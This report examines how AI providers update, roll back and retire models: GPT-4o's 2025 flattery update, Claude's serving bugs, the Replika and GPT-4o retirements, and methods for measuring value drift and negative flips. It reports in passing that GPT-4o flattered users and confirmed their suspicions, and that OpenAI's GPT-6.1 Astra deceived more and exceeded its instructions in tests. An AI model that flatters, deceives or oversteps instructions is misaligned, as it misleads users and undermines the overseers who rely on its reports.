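| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Claude, August and September 2025 | Claude Code, March and April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer changed | Weights | Serving software | Default setting, handling of past reasoning, system prompt |
| Intended or accidental | Deliberate update, accidental flattery | Accidental faults in routine changes | Deliberate cut in reasoning effort; the other harms were accidental |
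| Checks that failed | Offline evaluations and A/B test | Benchmarks and small-scale releases | Evaluations, code reviews and automated tests |
| Who noticed first | Some expert testers, vaguely | Users | Users |
| Time to reversal | About 5 days | 8 days for the quickest fix, 44 until the last was complete | 4 to 34 days |

OpenAI was probably faster because its fault was easy to notice and everyone had received the same update within a day. Anthropic had to separate several overlapping causes, each of which affected only some users some of the time. Once Anthropic had identified a faulty change, it could usually reverse the change quickly. It also reversed the token-picking change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug there.

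Anthropic took longest to reverse the lower reasoning effort, but it had announced that change, and users could raise the setting themselves without waiting for the reversal. Users affected by the memory bug had no setting that would fix it and no explanation of what was happening.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

OpenAI had promised to block launches over bad behaviour, and in September 2026 it dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In alignment tests, the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task.

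The Astra decision shows that bad behaviour can now stop a release, but this time OpenAI had poor test scores to rely on. In April 2025 the scores were good and only the testers' impressions were bad. OpenAI then promised to act on such impressions too, but this decision doesn't show whether it would do so when the scores are good.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The GPT-4o launch supports his argument, because OpenAI alone judged its testers' doubts about an update it wanted to release.

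OpenAI has also improved its pre-release testing. For GPT-6 Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Realistic tasks are a better guide to everyday use than exam questions, but simulating programming work is unlikely to reveal that a chatbot has begun to encourage a lonely person's suspicions.

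OpenAI has been less consistent in keeping its promise to explain limitations, since its October 2026 changelog entry for the chat-latest alias mentioned none. It promised a volunteer phase only "in some cases", so it could skip that phase for any particular update without breaking its promise.

Anthropic seems to have improved its checks on the layer that failed in 2025. In spring 2026 it could immediately confirm that its API and the software that runs the models were unaffected. But the new faults were in Claude Code itself. As in 2025, early complaints looked like normal variation, and the company's evaluations at first failed to reproduce the problem.

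Anthropic also promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code and that every change to its system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations. Changes that might make the model less capable would also get "soak periods", in which the company observes a change before releasing it more widely. Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers, which compensated them a little for their lost allowances but not for weeks of worse code.

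### What an advance notice could have said

Neither company could have warned users about a fault it had not recognised. In an honest notice, OpenAI would have told users that the GPT-4o update made better use of feedback and memory, and that people who had tried it liked it. Anthropic would have promised that its new code for picking tokens would be more accurate. Most users would have had no reason to refuse either change, so asking for their consent would not have protected them.

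Asking users might even have strengthened OpenAI's case for releasing the update. People who had tried the model seemed to like it, and the company gave their approval more weight than its experts' doubts. People often like flattery in a single answer, and the harm may become apparent only after the model has agreed with a bad plan for weeks.

A duty to list known doubts might have helped somewhat. OpenAI could have told users that some testers found the model's behaviour slightly off. Few users could have done much with such a vague warning, but an independent reviewer could have asked the testers for examples and requested another week of testing. Anthropic's staff had no comparable suspicion to report.

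With a public change log, Anthropic's users could at least have connected their worse answers with the traffic change of 29 August. Users also need information while the provider is still investigating a fault. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal during an incident, because otherwise they assume the problem is their own until a detailed explanation arrives several weeks later. A provider could announce an unusual rise in complaints before it knows the cause, though some of these announcements would be false alarms.

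### Trying an update on a small group first

Gradual rollout can limit the harm from an unforeseen fault. The provider first gives the update to a small share of users and expands it only if nothing goes wrong. If OpenAI had stopped at 5% of its weekly users, the flattery would have reached at most about 25 million people instead of 500 million.

However, both companies already tried changes on small groups. OpenAI ran its A/B test, and Anthropic normally released changes to "canary" groups first. These trials didn't reveal the faults, for different reasons. OpenAI measured whether people liked the answers, and they did. Anthropic's faults were rare and intermittent, which made them hard to detect in a small sample.

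Suppose users normally dislike 5% of Claude's answers. In a canary group that sends 1,000 requests, that makes about 50 bad answers, and chance alone will typically move the number up or down by about seven. A bug that spoils 0.8% of answers adds at most eight, which is easy to mistake for chance. With 100,000 requests, the bug would add almost 800 bad answers to the usual 5,000, while chance would typically shift the total by only about 70. A provider with a reliable count of bad answers would notice that increase, but Anthropic lacked such a count.

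Some faults can go undetected even in a larger trial, because a small group may not create the same conditions as the full service. The first bug became serious only after a later change to the traffic, and the third depended partly on how many requests the system processed together. Direct tests can be better for catching a specific symptom. After the second bug, for example, Anthropic began checking for unexpected characters before each deployment.

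Unlike users in an ordinary A/B test, volunteers know they are using a new version, so they can watch for changes and describe them. They have also accepted the risk for themselves. OpenAI would have learned much more from a volunteer's complaint that ChatGPT now praised every idea than it did from a thumbs-up. But people who sign up for early versions are often enthusiasts, and they may not include many users who turn to the chatbot in distress, for whom the April update was most dangerous.

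A provider that tests updates on volunteers also needs a waiting period and a rule for when to stop a release. Otherwise it can run the trial, hear the doubts and release the update anyway.

### Staying on the old version

A right to keep the previous version would have worked well for GPT-4o, because the fault was in the new weights and OpenAI still had the old ones, as the rollback showed. Users who kept the old version would never have used the flattering model. Those who had already switched could have gone back on Saturday instead of waiting until Tuesday or later.

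An option to switch back after trying an update would have been more useful than an option to refuse it beforehand, when nothing seemed wrong. But the people the model harmed most might not have switched back, because someone whose suspicions a chatbot keeps confirming may think it has improved.

The same right would have done little to protect users from Anthropic's bugs. In April 2024, after complaints about Claude 3, Willison (2024) quoted Anthropic's Jason Clinton as saying that every server loaded the same unchanging file and ran the same software, so "we don't see anywhere where drift could happen". The 2025 bugs were in the software around that file, and pinning a model doesn't freeze that software. Opus 3, released in early 2024, was among the affected models, and its users waited eight days longer for a fix than users of Haiku 3.5.

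Keeping the old serving software as well would have avoided the second and third bugs, but every retained copy would need its own maintenance and security fixes. Some customers were better protected because they used a different host. Neither bug affected Amazon's or Google's cloud services, and the routing bug, at its peak, affected only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and under 0.0004% on Google's. Those customers were fortunate, since a different bug could just as easily have affected only their host.

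Businesses can also repeat their own tests on a model whose name hasn't changed. Chishti and colleagues found that database code written by Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day but failed a safety-related test the next, while Sonnet 4.5's output stayed stable. They suspected an unannounced change to the infrastructure. The result could also be chance, because code from the same prompt passed in some of their repeated runs and failed in others. A business would therefore need to run each test many times before blaming an update.

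For ordinary ChatGPT users, such a right also depends on how long OpenAI keeps the old version running. The company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

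## Updates that change a model's character and values: Replika and GPT-4o

OpenAI and Anthropic reversed their faulty updates because they agreed with their users that something had gone wrong. Providers and users find it harder to agree when the provider changes a model's character on purpose. In February 2023, Replika's developer removed erotic role-play from the companion app. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users wanted the old character back, and both companies partly gave in.

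### Replika's change of character

Replika is a chatbot that can act as a friend, partner or spouse. About half of its users had a romantic relationship with it, and subscribers could exchange sexual messages with it.

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It strengthened its age checks and also removed erotic role-play for adults everywhere, without warning them. Chatbots that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let everyone who had joined before 1 February return to their original chatbot.

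A team led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analysed 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*). A text classifier labelled each post as positive, negative or neutral. After the change, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 per day, and positive posts from 24 to 60. The forums had become much busier, so the negative share of posts, which rose from about 25% to 38%, is more informative than the counts. The researchers found no comparable rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023.

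Posts with phrases such as "PTSD" or "I feel alone" rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of posts to 0.65%. Posts that mentioned a refund rose from 3 to 321. Two of the researchers then read 100 posts that software had labelled as sad. They found explicit sadness in 65, and in 40 the person linked it to the total loss of their Replika.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites the fivefold rise in mental health posts as part of the first causal evidence that changing an app can harm users. But De Freitas and colleagues describe this part of their work as correlational. The most upset users may have posted the most, and the count rose from only four posts.

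Their causal evidence comes from two experiments in which users of companion apps imagined an update to their own chatbot. In the first, 320 people read either that the chatbot had become cold and rejected them or that it hadn't changed. Some also read that they could return to the old version. In the second, 302 people read about either no change or one of two technical improvements. Everyone then rated how much they would mourn their original companion.

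| Imagined update | Average mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| First experiment: no change | 8.5 |
| No change, with an option to go back | 16.2 |
| Colder chatbot | 50.6 |
| Colder chatbot, with an option to go back | 39.0 |
| Second experiment: no change | 13.9 |
| Better understanding of language | 21.4 |
| Able to talk to, and fall in love with, many more users at once | 40.0 |

The option to go back reduced mourning for the colder chatbot by about a quarter, so a right to keep the old version would help but would not remove the distress. When the chatbot had not changed, the same option nearly doubled mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. Asking for consent to a trivial update could cause similar worry. The second experiment shows that providers can't assume users will welcome an improvement. But participants only imagined these updates, so the scores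 are more reliable for the direction of the effects than for their size in real life.

### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

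Users who chose GPT-4o were no longer guaranteed an answer from it. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

OpenAI announced the final retirement of GPT-4o on 29 January 2026, 15 days before it took effect. It gave three months' notice for the GPT-5 models it retired on the same day. OpenAI said that newer models now let users adjust traits such as warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people preferred it. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers could select a model, so if OpenAI counted free users too, most of the users it counted could not choose GPT-4o. If a service has 100 million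 users, 0.1% of them is still 100,000 people.

Developers could still call older snapshots of GPT-4o through the API. But on 17 February OpenAI shut down chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias for the version in ChatGPT. When Wu's paper appeared in August 2026, OpenAI had not released a dated snapshot of that version, and the most recent snapshot available was from November 2024. So even a user who paid for API access and set up her own chat program couldn't get back the model she had been talking to.

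### What the #keep4o protesters wanted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user, who called the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another, who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business, called its removal without notice a huge blow.

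Lai also examined what turned these individual complaints into a collective protest. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights, such as consent or a voice in decisions (27.7% against 14.9%). Of the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 used this language (51.6%), though the sample is small. Lai found no clear link between lost choice and expressions of grief. Leaving GPT-4o in the menu from the start might therefore have prevented much of the political anger, but people who lost the model later would still have grieved.

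Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, covering August 2025 to March 2026 and 38 languages. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an emotional relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility, 42% wanted access to the model, about 12% asked for a fairer transition, such as longer notice, and 1% wanted compensation or similar redress. OpenAI could have met the most common demand at little cost and without keeping GPT-4o running.

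Both studies selected posts by the campaign's hashtag, so they can show why protesters cared but not how many ChatGPT users agreed with them. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts. Human checks so far cover only the reasons, in a sample of 200 posts, and agreement was moderate to good for the main categories. The exact percentages for the demands are less certain.

### Promises about retired models

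In its retirement announcement, OpenAI promised to "always be clear about what's changing and when". It didn't set a minimum notice period for ChatGPT there, although it has one for developers. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* gives large organisations and universities somewhat more time by letting them turn on selected older models for a limited transition period.

Users who accepted a replacement could soon lose that too. OpenAI said that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1, but according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after removing GPT-4o.

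Anthropic went further on preservation in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* of November 2025, promising to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gives is the loss to users who value a particular model. Others are research, safety and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express.

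The commitment doesn't include continued access. Anthropic explains that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. It has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it formally retired on 5 January 2026 but still offers to paying users of its app and to developers on request. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it is not committing to do the same for every model.

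Storing a retired model's weights is valuable because the provider can restore the model if it later finds that the replacement is worse. But the software around the weights may change, as with a pinned model, so users of a companion model would need a promise that covers the software too.

### How to measure value drift

Users who found GPT-5 cold were comparing it with their memories of GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares the psychological safety of several GPT generations, found no earlier published study that tested such claims.

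A more reliable method is to give both versions the same prompts, such as moral dilemmas, political questions or requests that a model might refuse. Because a model may respond differently to the same prompt each time, the tester repeats each prompt and sorts the responses into categories. The distance between the two versions' distributions of responses measures the drift.

Suppose the old version supports more immigration in 40% of its answers, is neutral in 40% and opposes it in 20%, while the new version supports it in 55%, is neutral in 25% and opposes it in 20%. One common measure, the total variation distance, adds up the differences regardless of sign and halves the sum, which gives (15 + 15 + 0) / 2 = 15 percentage points. The tester also needs to know how much the answers vary by chance, and can measure this by running the old version several times. If those runs typically differ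 by 4 points, the 15-point difference between the versions is probably real.

An update could make a model more willing to help with half of the borderline requests and less willing to help with the other half, yet leave its overall refusal rate unchanged. Because averages can miss this kind of drift, the tester should also calculate the distance for each question.

Measuring changes in a model's values matters most for people who are affected by the model but never use it, such as job applicants, because they can't notice those changes the way Replika's users did.

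### Which training stage sets a model's values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Value Drifts* to find out when a model acquires its values during post-training. They chose 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, from prompts written by people in 75 countries. They collected five answers to each question at many points in the training of several Llama and Qwen models. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or be neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o's classifications 92% of the time.

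The team calculated drift as M = v(t′) − v(t), where v(t) is the average probability of one stance on a topic at an earlier point in training and v(t′) is that average at a later point. A positive M means the stance has become more common.

Most of the drift happened in the first stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on real conversations between people and an OpenAI chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly reaching its peak within the first 9% of the stage. When they trained the same model on artificial instructions for everyday tasks, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. The artificial set was meant to teach the model to follow instructions, so a provider that replaces one such set with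 another could change a model's politics unintentionally.

In the next stage, *preference optimisation*, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This stage usually changed the model's values less, because both answers in a pair tended to express similar values. Even so, one method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. When the researchers built pairs whose answers expressed clearly different values, this stage could reshape the model's values too. A provider therefore can't assume that a late adjustment to a model's style will leave its values unchanged.

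A second experiment suggests that models can amplify small imbalances in their training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on opinion survey answers from pairs of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in 11 proportions from 0% to 100%. They scored each model by dividing the number of its answers that matched the first group's majority view by the number that matched either group's. If Democrats were the first group and supplied 70% of the training examples, a score of 0.7 would match the mixture exactly, and a higher score would mean that the model had amplified the imbalance.

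On questions covered in training, all five sequences of training methods amplified the imbalance when the models answered directly. When the models reasoned first, their scores stayed close to the mixture. Cutting a model's reasoning time, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 Thinking, might therefore also affect its opinions.

Correcting the drift was sometimes difficult. Liu and colleagues started with 11 versions of a Llama model whose political leanings ranged from one extreme to the other. Further fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture of examples brought every version back to balance. Preference optimisation on a balanced mixture left the old leanings largely in place, and with some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture restored balance. These were small models with simplified training, so the results may not carry over to commercial systems. But they are a good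 reason for providers to keep the old weights, since they may not be able to train a model back to its former values.

### What a short questionnaire can miss

A model's answers to a few direct questions may not reveal how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose a provider trains a companion model to encourage users to see their friends. The new version gives a sensible answer when asked directly whether someone should rely on a chatbot for company, but during a long romantic role-play it might still plead with the user not to log off. A provider that tested the model only with a questionnaire would conclude that the update had worked, even though the users most at risk would notice no difference.

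The survey experiment supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues found that the models' opinions also moved in the expected direction on issues the training had not covered, though by less than on issues it had. Models with broadly similar final opinions could also differ in how easily their answers could be changed. Among models that ended up leaning Republican, one attempt to override the leaning changed 10% of answers if the first training stage had left the model neutral, but only 2% if that stage had already made it lean Republican. A simple questionnaire would put both kinds of model in the same category.

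A good test should therefore include long conversations as well as single questions, and simulate different kinds of users. For example, a tester who posed only as a conservative would have missed that xAI's Grok had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion.

Even a thorough test of this kind covers only what the model writes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic is increasingly concerned that reading models' outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems, because models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. It therefore sees a more urgent need for methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

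### When the provider considers the old version harmful

Providers sometimes change a model's character because they think the old one was bad for people. According to Wu, OpenAI counted a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Some of the people who relied most on GPT-4o asked to keep it.

They can argue that adults have the right to make choices others consider unwise. Someone who has talked to a model every day for a year knows what it does for her, while the provider mostly sees averages. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which Replika users reported less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts. The same team says typical users often have few friends offline or are going through a hard time, so they may have little to replace the chatbot with. Removing the model distresses them immediately, while the long-term harm the provider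 predicts may never happen.

Users also have reasons to doubt that a change is meant to protect them. The Italian authority's complaint about Replika's sexual content concerned minors. Age checks addressed that directly, but Luka also removed the feature for adults around the world who had paid for it. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it cited low use and better replacements and didn't mention emotional reliance. If OpenAI had evidence that the model was harming people, users couldn't examine it in the announcement.

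The provider can reply that a user's wish to keep a model is weak evidence that the model is good for them, because the model may have created the wish. The flattering version of GPT-4o from April 2025 had done well with users in tests. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that people may oppose a model's retirement because its developer optimised it for emotional attunement. *Alignment Is Not Enough* summarises a study of 582 Reddit posts about Replika, in which Laestadius and colleagues found patterns of dependence like those in dysfunctional human relationships. Some users felt that the chatbot had its own needs and emotions that they had to attend to.

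A provider can also compare millions of conversations and notice a danger that no single user would see. And it has to consider people who never agreed to the risk. If a chatbot keeps confirming a man's suspicion that his wife is poisoning him, his consent doesn't protect her. A company that honestly believes its product is doing this should not have to keep supplying it just because its customers are fond of it.

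The provider's argument is decisive when a version endangers children or people other than the user, and the provider should then be free to withdraw the model at once. The argument is much weaker when the only person at risk is an adult who understands the concern. Attachment alone doesn't prove harm. In a survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 120 Replika users expected to mourn their chatbot more than a favourite app or car but less than a pet, and people are allowed to keep pets they would mourn. To justify removing a companion model from adults, a provider should show that it leaves people worse off than the replacement would, and let someone independent check the evidence.

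A company can compromise between keeping a model for everyone and removing it completely. Luka restored the old Replika only for people who had joined before the change, so existing users kept their companions and new ones didn't form the same attachment. This is sensible when the harm is uncertain, but it leaves the old version with the people who probably depend on it most.

OpenAI's routing was more protective, because users could keep GPT-4o for most purposes while another model handled sensitive conversations. But those were the conversations in which attached users most wanted GPT-4o. In Wu's data, 21% of the posts with a specific demand opposed routing, filters or other interventions in the model's behaviour. A visible message when the switch happened would at least let people know which model was answering.

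*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that regulators have only a limited time to control how such models behave before attachment becomes widespread. This is a good reason for providers to test for emotional dependence before release, when they can still change a model's character without taking anything away from anyone. Once people are attached, a provider that withdraws a model, even with good reason, should explain why and, unless the danger is urgent, give them some time first. One user in Lai's study wished for a chance to say goodbye. OpenAI gave people no time to do so in August 2025, but gave them two weeks in 2026.

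## Testing a new version against the old one

A company that replaces a model can usually cite a better average score. Users who complain that the new version is worse may still be right, because an average doesn't show which answers changed. To find out, someone has to run both versions on the same cases and compare them answer by answer. Providers and their business customers can do this before an update takes effect, but outside researchers often have to discover first that the model has been updated.

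### How a better average can hide harm

Suppose a city's housing office uses a model to pick out applications that need urgent attention. The office tests an update on 1,000 old applications for which experienced staff have agreed on the right answer. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 850.

A *negative flip* is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A *positive flip* is the reverse. This test has 60 negative flips and 110 positive ones, for the net gain of 50. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the *negative flip rate* as the number of negative flips divided by the total number of cases, which here is 60 / 1,000 = 6%.

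Now suppose that 100 of the applicants wrote in a second language, and that the old version was right about 80 of them.

| | All 1,000 applicants | 100 writing in a second language | Other 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 800 | 80 | 720 |
| New version right | 850 | 70 | 780 |
| Negative flips | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| Positive flips | 110 | 2 | 108 |
| Negative flip rate | 6% | 12% | 5.3% |

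The update helps most applicants but makes the model clearly worse for people writing in a second language. *McNemar's test*, a standard method for paired results, can check whether chance might explain these differences. It uses only the cases that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of these cases would be as likely to favour one as the other. With b negative flips and c positive ones, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and chance alone would push it above 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

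For all applicants, the statistic is (60 − 110)² / 170 = 14.7. Chance would produce a value that high less than once in 5,000 tests, so the office can be confident that the new version is better overall. For the 100 second-language applicants, the statistic is (12 − 2)² / 14 = 7.1. The formula is only approximate for so few flips, but an exact calculation gives a 1.3% probability of a split at least this uneven by chance, so the decline for this group is probably real too. If the office ran only the overall test, it would have strong statistical evidence for releasing the update and would miss the harm to second-language applicants.

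The office should treat the result for the smaller group with some caution if it looked at many groups. With 20 groups, chance alone would make about one of them look significantly better or worse. A strict tester would divide the 5% threshold by 20, to 0.25%, and a probability of 1.3% would no longer count as significant. But missing this stricter threshold would be a poor reason to release the update. The office should collect several hundred more applications from people writing in a second language and repeat the test on those.

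McNemar's test also detects only a net change. If an update caused 60 negative and 60 positive flips, the statistic would be zero, even though 120 applicants would get a different result. The test also counts every flip equally, so failing to flag a family facing eviction tomorrow counts the same as wrongly marking a routine request as urgent.

A tester should first compare the old version with itself, as when measuring value drift, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, two runs of the same version would produce a negative flip rate of about 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%.

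*Beyond the Mean* (2026) handles this variation with a method adapted from clinical psychology, where therapists need to know whether a patient's score has changed by more than the measurement error. The tester asks each question many times, divides the change in accuracy by its estimated error, and treats the change as reliable if the result exceeds 1.96. If the old version answers a question correctly in nine of ten runs and the new version in five of ten, the result is about 2.2 on a standard estimate of the error, so the change counts as reliable. A fall to seven of ten gives about 1.2, which is below the threshold.

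### Training a new version to keep the old one's correct answers

A new mistake can do more damage than an old one because people have learned when to trust the system. Bansal and colleagues, in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describe this knowledge as a mental model of which cases the AI gets right. People develop it over many interactions, and it helps them decide when to follow the AI's advice. If the housing office's model has always recognised eviction notices, staff may stop checking for them. An update that makes the model miss some notices would catch staff unprepared, even if it improved the model elsewhere.

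*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) explains that traditional software regression tests don't work well for neural networks, because developers can't divide a network into functions to check separately. The paper instead makes a low negative flip rate a condition of training. It also finds that combining several models reduces negative flips.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, most of them at Apple, showed in *MUSCLE* (2024) how common negative flips are in language models. They trained the open model Llama 1 and its successor Llama 2 for the same tasks in the same way. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy hardly changed, from 72.74% to 72.91%. But 10.27% of the answers went from right to wrong, and slightly more must have gone from wrong to right. So on about a fifth of the questions, only one of the two models was right.

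Llama 2 solved 33.09% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 24.45% for Llama 1. The negative flip rate was 8.49% of all problems. Because Llama 1 had solved only about a quarter of them, Llama 2 failed on more than a third of the problems Llama 1 got right. This second figure is more informative for someone who relied on the old model's correct answers. Some researchers calculate the negative flip rate as a share of those correct answers, so readers need to check which cases a published rate includes.

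To reduce flips, Echterhoff and colleagues trained a compatibility adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the new model. During training, they checked each token the model predicted. If the prediction was right, they kept the model close to the ordinary new version, and if it was wrong, they moved the model closer to the old version. On HellaSwag, this cut Llama's negative flips by 40% and raised accuracy to 79.53%.

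The method worked less well when the new model was far better than the old one. In an update to Phi, a small model, the adapter lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 30.02% to 26.99% and prevented only 2% of the negative flips. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that the old model could pass on its biases, but they did not study this. A provider that wanted to stop treating some applicants unfairly would not want to preserve all of the old model's behaviour.

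More recent research has tried to catch flips after release. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined six updates to open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, for example, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that would let software send such questions back to the old model.

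The new model's confidence in its answer was the best sign for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, differences between the two versions' probabilities more often added useful information. No sign was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely helped. Sending risky questions to the old model requires keeping both versions running. Customers of closed models can't use the method on their own, because most of the signs depend on access to the model's internal calculations.

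Another paper, *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), uses the negative flip rate to limit how many correct answers a model loses when it is made to decline questions it can't answer. A provider could treat a new safety filter similarly and decide before release how many harmless requests the filter may block.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

In the best-known comparison of two versions of a commercial model, the results depended heavily on what the testers counted as a right answer. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was to say whether a number is prime. In an early result reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

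The response *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that "yes" was the correct answer to all of those questions. It tested the models on 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime", while the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". The update had changed the model's guess, and neither version could do the task.

The study's final version also included 500 non-prime numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. But Chen and colleagues drew these numbers at random, so more than half were probably even, and a model can easily reject an even number. The critics prevented such shortcuts by removing every number with a factor below 30. The two results are therefore compatible, and the final figures still don't show that the March version could reliably test whether a number was prime.

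The programming results had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. But the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share that passed was 52% for the March version and 70% for the June version, so GPT-4 had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction about format.

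The critics distinguish a model's *capability*, or what it can do, from its *behaviour*, or what it does in response to a given prompt. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability. But they agreed that a change in behaviour can be just as disruptive for users, and that it is little comfort that the right new prompt would still bring out the old ability. If a company had fed GPT-4's code directly into another program, most of its requests would have failed in June.

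For decisions about consent, behaviour matters more than ability, because people experience only what the model does. But a tester should still report changes in format and ability separately, because a deployer can remove formatting marks with a few lines of code but may need to replace a model that no longer finds the right answer.

The study's less famous result on questions from a US medical licensing exam is harder to explain away. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the negative flip rate must have been between about 4% and 8%. Some of the changes would have happened without an update, since a model's answers vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues measured this variation on a set of opinion questions. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, compared with 2.8% when they ran the March version twice and 7.0%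 when they ran the June version twice.

### How outsiders detect a change

Chen and colleagues knew there were two versions because OpenAI labeled them with different dates. A customer who uses an alias, or a model hosted by another company, may not know whether the model has changed. Researchers have developed ways to detect a change from the model's answers alone.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a sample of answers from an *endpoint*, the address to which software sends its requests, with a sample from a trusted copy of the model or from the same endpoint at an earlier date. In their main experiments, the researchers used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected about ten answers per prompt for each sample.

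They then measured how similar the answers were by counting the positions at which two answers had the same word or character. If the model hasn't changed, an old answer should be about as similar to a new answer as to another old one. The distance between the samples is

similarity among old answers + similarity among new answers − 2 × similarity between old and new answers.

Suppose two old answers match at 30% of positions on average, two new answers also match at 30%, and an old and a new answer match at 20%. The distance is then 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.20. If the model had not changed, the distance would be close to zero. To test whether chance could explain the result, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and count how often a random split produces a distance at least as large.

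With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected a typical change, such as storing the weights less precisely, 77.4% of the time. The researchers then applied a stricter version to 31 endpoints where nine companies hosted Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Testing each endpoint cost less than a dollar. All the endpoints of Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. The paper discloses this connection and notes that none of the companies saw the results before publication.

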